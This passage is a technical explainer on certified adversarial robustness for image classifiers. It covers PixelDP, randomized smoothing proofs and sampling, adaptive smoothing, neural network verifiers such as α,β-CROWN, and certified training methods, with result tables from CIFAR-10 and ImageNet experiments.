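The certificate is still useful if an attacker has already changed the image the model receives. It covers every image within the certified radius of the received one. If the original is within that radius, the model would have given it the same label. The label may still be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error.

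Lecuyer and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, accepting only predictions with a certified radius of at least 0.05. More than 60% of images qualified, and the model classified 93.9% of those correctly. Under attack, its accuracy on the accepted images was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. This comparison favours PixelDP, because Madry's network had to classify every image, including the hard ones. A fairer test would have let Madry's network reject its least confident predictions too.

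The second use is to calculate certified accuracy on a test set. The designer does this before deployment, so the deployed system does not have to certify each prediction and runs the model fewer times.

### Accuracy and certificates in the experiments

Lecuyer and colleagues trained networks on five image datasets for several design bounds, all with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

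| Design bound L | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 99.2 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 78.6 | 77.5 |
| 0.03 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 93.3 | 73.4 | – |
| 0.1 | 99.1 | 93.1 | 87.0 | 62.4 | 68.3 |
| 0.3 | 98.2 | 79.6 | 70.9 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 28.2 | 44.3 | 22.1 | 37.7 |

The paper's text gives 37.7% instead of 44.3% for CIFAR-10 at the largest bound, apparently repeating the ImageNet figure. Clean accuracy falls as the noise increases, and for MNIST at the largest bound it is about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

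On ImageNet, the network with L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at an L2 radius of 0.09. An attack of that size can change one colour value by 23 levels out of 255, or 100 values by about 2 levels each. No earlier defence had offered a guarantee for such a network, but this one covers only very small changes.

More noise reduces certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at larger ones. The slides of Lecuyer and colleagues report certified accuracy for two ImageNet networks, whose clean accuracies match those of the networks with L = 0.1 and L = 0.3:

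| Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 0.05 (%) | Certified at 0.1 (%) | Certified at 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| 58 | 53 | 49 | 40 |

The sudden drop to zero in the first row is probably due to the limit of 1 on ε in the Gaussian formula. For a given amount of noise and δ, that limit caps the certified radius of every image, even when the network is very confident.

### Attacks on the certified networks

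Lecuyer and colleagues also attacked their own defence. They adapted a leading attack of the time by averaging its gradient over 20 draws of noise, because an attack that follows a single draw may fail even if the model isn't robust. At an L2 distance of 0.5, the undefended Inception network classified 11% of images correctly, while the version defended with L = 0.1 classified more than 60% correctly. At 1.5, the figures were zero and 30%. The defended network's certificates don't cover attacks at either distance, so its accuracy against them is only an empirical result.

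Normally the network gives every label a score on each run. Lecuyer and colleagues also tried giving the top label a score of 1 and all others zero. This raised certified accuracy, because it moved the average scores further apart and allowed a tighter margin of error, but it slightly lowered accuracy under attack. A developer who used only one of these measures would therefore choose a different design depending on which one it was.

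Unlike Madry and colleagues' network, PixelDP came with a proof. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP with L = 0.1 had almost the same clean accuracy as that network, 87.0% against 87.3%. Its accuracy under L2 attacks was similar or slightly higher up to a distance of about 1.2. Madry and colleagues' network did better against L-infinity attacks, which it had been trained to resist. At an L-infinity limit of 0.01, PixelDP's accuracy was 69%, 8 percentage points lower than the other network's. At 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy was zero and the other network's was 22%.

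PixelDP's certificates against L-infinity attacks were also weak. An earlier provable defence had certified 91.6% of MNIST digits at an L-infinity limit of 0.1. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 produces an L2 distance of 2.8, so an L2 certificate would need that radius to cover the same attacks. PixelDP certified the same share of digits only up to an L2 radius of 0.19. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledged that a practical defence against L-infinity attacks would need tighter bounds.

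### The cost in computing time

PixelDP adds little to training time. A training step for the CIFAR-10 network took 0.65 seconds without the defence and at most 0.66 seconds with it, an increase of about 1.5%. Adversarial training takes much more computation because it requires attacking the training images at every step.

PixelDP is slow at making predictions. One run took 0.01 seconds, and the 300 runs that a certificate typically needs took 0.42 seconds, or 42 times as long. For a label alone, 25 runs are enough, and they take about three times as long as one. Running them in parallel saves time but not computation.

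### Privacy of pixels and privacy of training data

Most work on differential privacy in machine learning protects the people whose data trained the model. Methods such as DP-SGD limit how much the finished model depends on any one training example. PixelDP instead limits how much a prediction depends on small changes to the input image. Lecuyer and colleagues explain that neither guarantee implies the other.

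If a hospital uses DP-SGD to train a classifier on its patients' X-rays, someone who studies the finished model can learn little about whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training set, but a faint pattern added to a new X-ray may still change the diagnosis. PixelDP can certify a diagnosis against such patterns, but the model may reveal details of the X-rays it was trained on. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) also points out this privacy gap in PixelDP, and combines the two kinds of protection in one model.

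Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, define a randomized classifier as robust if nearby inputs always produce similar distributions of outputs. They show that this definition is equivalent to a general form of differential privacy when both use the same measure of similarity. The equivalence holds when both definitions refer to the same input, so a model that protects the privacy of its training data is not necessarily robust to adversarial examples. Similar distributions also do not guarantee the same label, so PixelDP needs a gap between the top two scores.

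PixelDP does not keep the image secret either. Its noise hides only differences up to about the size of the attack, and Lecuyer and colleagues point out that the averaged scores are not differentially private. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reverses PixelDP's approach by using certified robustness to protect the privacy of a person's input to a model.

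## Tighter guarantees from randomized smoothing

PixelDP's certified radii were small partly because its proof underestimated the defence's robustness. Two other groups soon proved larger radii for the same kind of noisy prediction.

Researchers now call the method randomized smoothing. It starts from any ordinary model, called the base classifier. The program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, the base classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes. PixelDP differs only in that it averages scores instead of counting votes and can add the noise after the first layer. Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP because their proof does not use differential privacy.

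### A first improvement from Rényi divergence

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaced differential privacy with Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A parameter α, greater than 1, sets how much weight the measure gives to outcomes that are much more likely under one distribution than the other.

Their proof compares how much an attack can change the votes with how much the votes must change before another label wins. If an attack moves an image by an L2 distance r, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the divergence between the noisy copies of the old and new images is αr²/(2σ²). Labelling the copies cannot increase this figure. Li and colleagues then proved that the winning label can change only if the divergence is at least

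−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = [½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α))

Here p_A is the top label's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. The prediction is safe if αr²/(2σ²) is below this threshold for at least one α. The certified radius is the largest r that meets this condition, so the program searches for the α that gives the largest r.

For attacks that limit the sum of the pixel changes (the L1 norm), Li and colleagues used Laplace noise and derived a simpler formula for the radius, −λ log(1 − p_A + p_B), where λ is the scale of the noise. With two labels, this is the largest radius that can be proved from the votes alone. They also trained the base classifier with a penalty for giving different outputs on a clean image and a noisy copy, which raises p_A and therefore the radius.

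### The worst classifier that fits the votes

For L2 attacks and Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be certified from the votes. The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B.

Suppose an attacker changes the image x to x + δ, at distance r from x. The smoothed classifier still returns A if the base classifier labels more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ as A. The proof assumes only that the base classifier labels a share p_A of the noisy copies of x as A. Among all base classifiers that meet this condition, it finds the one that labels the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ as A. If that share is still more than half, the smoothed classifier returns A at x + δ for every base classifier that meets the condition.

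The noisy copies form two clouds of the same shape, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. The worst classifier must give label A to a region that holds p_A of the first cloud, and that region should hold as little as possible of the second. At any point, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

exp[(2rs − r²) / (2σ²)]

where s is how far the point lies from x in the direction of the attack. The ratio depends only on s and grows with it. Points with a small s hold a lot of the first cloud for the amount they hold of the second, so the worst classifier labels every point below some threshold of s as A and every other point as B. Any other region would contain a piece above the threshold. Swapping that piece for an equal share of the first cloud below the threshold would reduce A's votes at x + δ further.

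This argument is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best test for telling two distributions apart. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary between A and B at right angles to the attack.

The radius now follows from one-dimensional arithmetic, because the noise in the direction of the attack is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. For region A to hold p_A of the first cloud, the threshold must be at s = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The second cloud is centred at s = r, so A's share of the votes there is

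Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

This share is above one half exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius for two labels.

With more labels, the worst classifier has two flat boundaries. The region for A lies on the side away from the attack, and the region for the runner-up lies on the side the attack moves towards. A's share falls to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the runner-up's rises to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two are equal when r reaches

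R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The smoothed classifier's prediction is the same at every point closer than R to the input. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including a network of any size or design.

### Three radii for one image

Suppose σ is 0.5 and, for one image, the top label gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up gets 1%. The three proofs give different radii for this image.

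| Proof | Calculation | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.5 × 1 / √(2 ln(1.25/0.246)) | 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | √(2 × 0.25 × 2.55 / 1.4) | 0.95 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) | 1.16 |

The PixelDP row uses ε = 1, the largest value that PixelDP's formula for Gaussian noise allows, because a smaller ε would give a smaller radius. The condition for a certificate then permits a δ of up to (0.99 − e² × 0.01)/(1 + e) = 0.246. In the next row, the best α is roughly 1.4, and at that value the divergence must reach 2.55 before the label can change.

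PixelDP's proof is loose because it greatly overestimates how much an attack can change the votes. At a distance of 0.28, it guarantees the top label only 27% of the votes, no more than the runner-up could have. Cohen and colleagues' worst-case calculation shows that the top label keeps at least 96%.

The limit on ε also caps PixelDP's radius at 0.57σ, even if every vote goes to one label. With σ = 0.5 the cap is 0.285, and its radius for the image above is close to that. The radius that Cohen and colleagues derive, by contrast, grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

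### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call their guarantee tight, and a second theorem makes this precise. For any change longer than R, some base classifier produces exactly the same votes at x but makes the smoothed classifier give a different answer at the changed image. That base classifier is the worst case from the proof. The noise level and the two vote shares alone are therefore not enough to certify any larger region containing the ball of radius R.

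The true radius of a particular smoothed classifier may still be much larger than its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues constructed an extreme example with a single number as input. With σ = 1, suppose the base classifier labels inputs between −0.613 and 0.613 as B and everything else as A. At zero, A gets 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is 0.1. But moving the input either way increases A's share, so the smoothed classifier answers A everywhere and no attack can succeed.

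Smoothing does not change the predictions of a linear base classifier with two labels. Its certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary, so an attack just beyond the radius always succeeds. Neural networks are not linear, and their true radii can exceed the certified ones. Proving a larger radius for the same network and noise would require more information about the network than the two vote shares.

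Lyu and colleagues note that the formula also works for average scores between 0 and 1. It therefore applies to PixelDP's predictions. In the earlier PixelDP example, an image with average scores of 0.90 and 0.10 got no certificate at the design bound. With the same noise, the tight formula certifies it at 3.25 times that bound.

In *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined whether another kind of noise might do better than Gaussian noise. They calculated a minimum amount of noise that any smoothing method needs under a definition of robustness based on Rényi divergence. For L2 attacks, Gaussian noise exceeds this minimum by a factor that grows only as √(log d), where d is the number of values in the image. Leaving constants aside, √(log d) is about 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for a standard-size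 ImageNet image. Zheng and colleagues concluded that Gaussian noise is an appropriate choice, although the result leaves room for a moderate improvement.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares for a large network, but the theorem also holds with a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B. Cohen and colleagues obtain these bounds by sampling:

1. Label 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
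2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A, a figure that the true share is at least as large as with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the label with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second sample must be new. If the program used the same votes to choose the label and measure its lead, it would tend to pick a label whose count happened to be high, and the stated confidence would be wrong.

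The procedure assumes that all the remaining votes could belong to one rival, rather than estimating the runner-up's share. According to Cohen and colleagues, this is usually close to the truth, but it can make the guarantee weaker than necessary when the votes are scattered. If the top label has 45% of the votes and no rival has more than 5%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.76σ, but the procedure abstains.

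Estimating p_A from samples reduces the radius slightly. If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the top label, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.145 instead of the 1.163 that p_A = 0.99 would give. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the radius would be about 1.0.

A finite sample limits the certified radius even when the vote is unanimous. After n votes for the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81, so no image can have a certified radius above 3.81σ. A radius of 4σ would need about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ would need about 24 million. The cap applies even to a base classifier that gives every image the same label, although no attack on it could succeed.

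Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues showed how to correct for this by calculating a lower bound on the true share of certified test images. For a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images, the lower bound is about 48%. The choice of images matters more, because with a random sample of 500, the figure for the whole test set could easily be 4 percentage points higher or lower.

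A program that only needs a label can use fewer votes. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, 100 votes took 0.15 seconds, and the program answered correctly on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%. However, an attacker can make the program abstain. Near the edge of the certified ball, the top label may have barely more votes than its rival, and a small sample cannot establish which is ahead. The certificate guarantees that an exact count would not produce a different winner, but not that a program with 100 votes will answer.

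### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers, each on images with the same level of noise it would face in use. Training on noisy images is necessary because they look very different from the clean photographs in an ordinary training set. In experiments, certified accuracy was lower when the training noise didn't match the noise in use, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

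The table gives the results in per cent, for a sample of 500 test images.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The best certified accuracy is 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. The paper's summary table lists the 19% under σ = 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 57%. This must be a mistake, because the number of samples limits the radius that network can certify to 1.9. The paper's appendix attributes the 19% to the network with σ = 1, which has a clean accuracy of 44%.

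The caps are also why certified accuracy falls suddenly to zero. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95. More noise raises the cap but lowers certified accuracy at small radii, as it did for PixelDP.

PixelDP's ImageNet network with a design bound of 0.1 had almost the same clean accuracy as the first network in the table, and its noise also had a standard deviation of about 0.25. However, its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.2 was zero. The two networks have different designs, but much of the difference in radius comes from the proof. With this much noise, PixelDP's analysis could not certify any image at a radius above 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.14, so the first network's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 would be zero instead of 49%.

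Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with the strongest of three earlier deterministic methods on CIFAR-10, using the same network architecture for both. Smoothing gave higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, and at every radius when it used a larger base classifier. The comparison slightly favours smoothing, because its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence, whereas the deterministic ones are certain.

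The formula for R doesn't contain the number of pixels, but the certified radius can still grow with the size of the picture because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger pictures tolerate more noise. If a classifier first averages each block of two by two pixels, the averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise. A picture with twice the width and height can therefore take twice the noise and keep the same label, which doubles its certified radius. This argument applies to L2 attacks, but robustness to L-infinity attacks is harder to certify in large pictures.

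### Privacy as a hypothesis test

Cohen and colleagues' work seemed to make differential privacy unnecessary for randomized smoothing. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues, including Lecuyer, showed that f-DP, a newer definition of differential privacy, gives the same radius as Cohen's method. They wanted to use differential privacy again because it has well-developed rules for combining several noisy steps.

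f-DP describes privacy as a guessing game. An observer sees one output of a randomized computation and has to decide whether the input was X or a nearby X′. The observer can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is guessing X′ when the input was X, and a miss, which is guessing X when the input was X′. The computation is f-DP if every observer whose false-alarm rate is a has a miss rate of at least f(a). A higher f means more privacy, since the two inputs are harder to tell apart.

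For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and inputs at distance r, the function is

f(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r/σ)

If r and σ are both 0.5, an observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate will have a miss rate of at least Φ(1.645 − 1) = 74%.

In the robustness proof, the observer guesses X when the base classifier outputs the top label, and X′ otherwise. The false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A, so the miss rate is at least f(1 − p_A). A miss occurs when the classifier outputs the top label on a noisy copy of X′, so the top label's share of the votes at X′ is also at least f(1 − p_A). For Gaussian noise, this bound equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), the same expression as in the proof by Cohen and colleagues. A similar argument limits the runner-up's share and gives the same R.

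The older definition gave a smaller radius because it keeps less information about the trade-off between the two errors. A single pair of values for ε and δ describes that trade-off with straight lines that lie below the true curve, whereas f-DP keeps the whole curve. PixelDP's smaller radius therefore came from how its designers measured the effect of the noise, and the noise itself is as good a basis for proof as they had supposed.

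### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

Ordinary randomized smoothing treats every image alike. Adapting to each image, for example by ignoring the background, could work better, but it can invalidate the proof. The theorem assumes the same noise at x and at x + δ. If the noise depends on the image, an attacker may be able to influence it. Lyu and colleagues found that most earlier adaptive defences had no proof or an unsound one.

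Their solution, which they named Adaptive Randomized Smoothing (ARS), lets every step see the image only through noise and includes every step in the guarantee. A later step may depend in any way on the outputs of earlier ones, provided that its own privacy guarantee holds whatever those outputs were. If the steps have noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the certified radius is that of ordinary smoothing with a noise level of

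σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

For example, two steps with a noise level of 0.71 each count as one step with a noise level of 0.5. This is the noise that would be left after optimally averaging independent noisy copies of the image, so adaptation does not reduce the certified radius.

Lyu and colleagues used this result to build a two-step defence against L-infinity attacks. The first step adds noise to the whole image, and a small network uses the noisy copy to produce a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two noisy images.

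The mask helps by reducing how far the attacker can move the image. An attacker who can change each of d values by up to r can move the full image an L2 distance of up to √d × r. If the mask removes three quarters of the values, the attacker can move the masked image only half as far. The second step then needs half as much noise for the same guarantee, so the classifier receives a clearer version of the important part of the image. Masking does not help in this way against L2 attacks, because the attacker can put the whole change into the values that the mask keeps.

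The gains depended on how much of each image was irrelevant to the task. Lyu and colleagues tested ARS on CIFAR-10 pictures placed on larger backgrounds and on CelebA face photographs, where the model had to decide whether the mouth was slightly open. The table compares ARS with ordinary smoothing. Accuracy at a radius of zero is clean accuracy.

| Images | Noise σ | L-infinity radius | Ordinary smoothing (%) | ARS (%) |
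|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no background | 1.0 | 0 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10 on a 96 by 96 background | 1.0 | 0 | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 0 | 91.0 | 94.3 |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 0.004 | 45.0 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0 | 57.2 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.001 | 48.9 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.005 | 21.7 | 23.1 |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 200 test images. With the largest background, ARS was 15 percentage points ahead of the best alternative, a method that learns the shape of the noise during training. An earlier method, which has a sound guarantee but adapts only the amount of noise, had lower clean accuracy than ordinary smoothing in every CIFAR-10 setting. On CIFAR-10 images without a background, using one fixed mask for every image did about as well as ARS.

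The large improvements therefore come from tests designed to reward adaptation, and the gain on unmodified ImageNet is at most 1.6 percentage points. The radii are also tiny. The ImageNet certificate at 0.001 covers changes of only about a quarter of one pixel level out of 255 (about 0.004). ARS is more convincing as a demonstration that a proof can cover an adaptive system than as a practical defence against L-infinity attacks.

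ARS also takes more computation. On CIFAR-10 images without a background, one certificate took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing on the same processor. Lyu and colleagues suggested combining ARS with other improvements to smoothing, such as adversarial training and removing noise with diffusion models, but did not test these combinations. They also suggested using DP-SGD, the method for training models privately, to analyse defences that adjust to each input by further optimization.

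Researchers were still using the link with privacy in 2026. Yan and colleagues relied on it for their certified vision transformers, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, includes a section titled "Randomized Smoothing via Privacy".

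## Deterministic guarantees from bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

Randomized smoothing estimates a model's votes from random samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Two other methods have no sampling error because they calculate limits on a network's output directly. Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network can produce for a set of inputs. Lipschitz networks are designed to limit how fast their output can change as the input changes, so one run of the network is enough to certify an image.

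In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that an error rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. They also object to running a network thousands or tens of thousands of times per image, which has limited most tests of smoothing to 1,000 images or fewer.

The computation required is a stronger objection to randomized smoothing than the error rate. For an image that wins 99,000 of 100,000 votes, lowering the permitted chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the certified radius by less than 1%. But no number of samples reduces the chance of error to zero.

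### Why exact verification is hard

To verify an image, a program searches the norm ball for the smallest lead of the correct label's score over any other label's. If that lead is above zero, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

Most work on this problem concerns networks of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum, z, of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is on when z is positive and off otherwise. If every unit stayed on or stayed off throughout the ball, the network would be linear there and the smallest lead would be easy to find. Usually some units are on in part of the ball and off in the rest. Ten such units have up to 1,024 combinations of on and off, and 100 have up to about 10^30.

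Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves an image robust or finds a change to it that alters the prediction. An incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes cannot decide. The running time of complete verifiers grows exponentially in the worst case (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so a fast method for every ReLU network would also give a fast method for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

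One of these problems, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can represent the whole list, with each variable as an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, one unit computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable x, two more units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero rules out inputs that are neither true nor false. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. The permitted inputs form an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every variable is 0.5, so looking for such an input is the same kind of search that a robustness proof requires.

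*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes test networks that encode 3-SAT in this way. A list of 500 clauses with 100 variables needs only one layer of 700 units. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular image classifier may be much easier to verify.

### From intervals to exact answers

Interval bound propagation is the simplest incomplete method. It stores a lowest and a highest value for every number in the network. For a layer with weights W and constants b, it works with the centre and the radius (half the width) of each interval:

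new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the program applies it to both ends of the interval.

Suppose a network has two inputs, 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Two identical units both compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The output is always exactly 0, whatever the attacker does. Interval arithmetic gives a different picture:

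1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ends are positive, so each unit's output has the same range.
3. The difference between the units lies between 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

This range is valid, since it contains the true output, 0, but it is much too wide. The calculation allows one unit to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest, although the two are always equal. If the label changed only when the output fell below −0.3, intervals could not certify the image, even though no attack could succeed. These errors grow with network depth.

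A tighter method keeps a formula for how each unit depends on the inputs. In this example both units stay on throughout the ball, so each equals x₁ − x₂, and subtracting one formula from the other gives exactly 0.

Units that can be either on or off need an approximation. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.2, z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero, where the graph of the ReLU bends. A convex relaxation replaces the bent line over this range with the smallest triangle that contains it. At any given z, the two units can then differ by at most the height of the triangle, which reaches its maximum of 0.0875 at z = 0. The output therefore lies between −0.0875 and 0.0875, while interval bounds give −0.7 to 0.7. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used a convex relaxation in 2018 to train networks that they could certify.

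Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. When z is negative, both units output 0, and when z is positive, both output z, so the verifier finds that their difference is exactly 0 in either case. In a larger network, the verifier calculates a bound for each case, discards the cases it has proved safe and splits the others again. There are finitely many cases, so the method is complete, but it is practical only if the bounds are tight enough to discard most cases early.

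The verifier α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) combines these ideas. It bounds each ReLU from above and below with straight lines and carries the lines through the network, a calculation that runs quickly on graphics processors. For a ReLU that can be on or off, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The α refers to adjusting these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β refers to including the conditions from each split, such as "z is positive", in the same calculation.

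### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The organizers of VNN-COMP, an annual contest, run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025 and that the main track had 16 sets of problems. The 2026 contest had 13 verifiers and 24 sets, with a total of 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

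Branching, or splitting a problem into cases, accounts for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then calculates linear bounds without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple was run on fewer problem sets.

Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. The ACAS Xu problems concern 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first studied these problems, some took days to solve and others were never solved. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

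Larger networks remain difficult. The contest's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 60%. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 problems in a new set from networks trained for certification, and Vibecheck settled 33. The set was meant to be hard, since it included 18 problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

### Training a network to be verifiable

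A verifier can certify little about a network that was not trained with verification in mind. Melis and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN on adversarially trained networks, including one for CIFAR-10 that was 72.4% accurate under AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of 2/255. They reported a certified accuracy of approximately zero for each network, because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures in a row would not be surprising even if the true certified accuracy were as high as 25%, but it is clearly far below 72.4%.

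Certified training includes the bounds in the training loss. For each training image, the program calculates the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the correct label's score at its lowest and every other label's score at its highest, then adjusts the weights to improve them. An interval's radius grows with the absolute size of the weights, so training shrinks weights that widen the intervals without helping the classification.

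In the example with two identical units, suppose the output is w times the first unit minus w times the second. The output is always 0, but with the original changes of 0.1, the interval runs from −0.4w to 0.4w. Training against the interval pushes w towards zero, which tightens the bound without changing the output. In a real classifier, a small difference between two large quantities may distinguish a cat from a dog. The interval lets each quantity vary independently over its full range, so training discourages this comparison too. The network becomes easier to verify because it computes a simpler function, but its clean accuracy usually falls.

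Networks trained on tighter relaxations consistently do worse than networks trained on intervals. Melis and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this to the training loss, which tighter relaxations make discontinuous and harder to minimize. Other work they cite found that interval training makes the intervals more accurate for the finished network, while training on other relaxations does not.

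Recent methods mix the interval loss with adversarial training:

loss = (1 − α) × loss on attacked images + α × interval loss

This α is a weight between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α in α,β-CROWN. The mixed loss is not a valid bound on the worst case, but this does not weaken the certificates, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes the adversarial part. It first trains a "teacher" network by adversarial training, then trains a "student" of the same design so that its output on an attacked image matches the teacher's output on the clean one. The interval loss keeps the student verifiable. On CIFAR-10, α was 0.01 at a limit of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. In an experiment on another set of images, lowering α raised clean accuracy throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

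The table compares AD-CERT with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, all under L-infinity limits. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
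| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

SABR calculates intervals over a small box around an attacked image instead of the whole ball. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with the smaller box. MTL-IBP uses the plain mixed loss described above. CC-DIST also learns from a teacher, but it copies the teacher's internal features instead of its final output.

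At 2/255, the newer methods certify about 8 to 9 percentage points more images than intervals alone, and their clean accuracy is at least 9 points higher. At 8/255, every method except SortNet certifies between 35.2% and 35.9% of images. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Over three random seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a standard deviation of 0.90, and AD-CERT averaged 35.78% with a standard deviation of 0.15.

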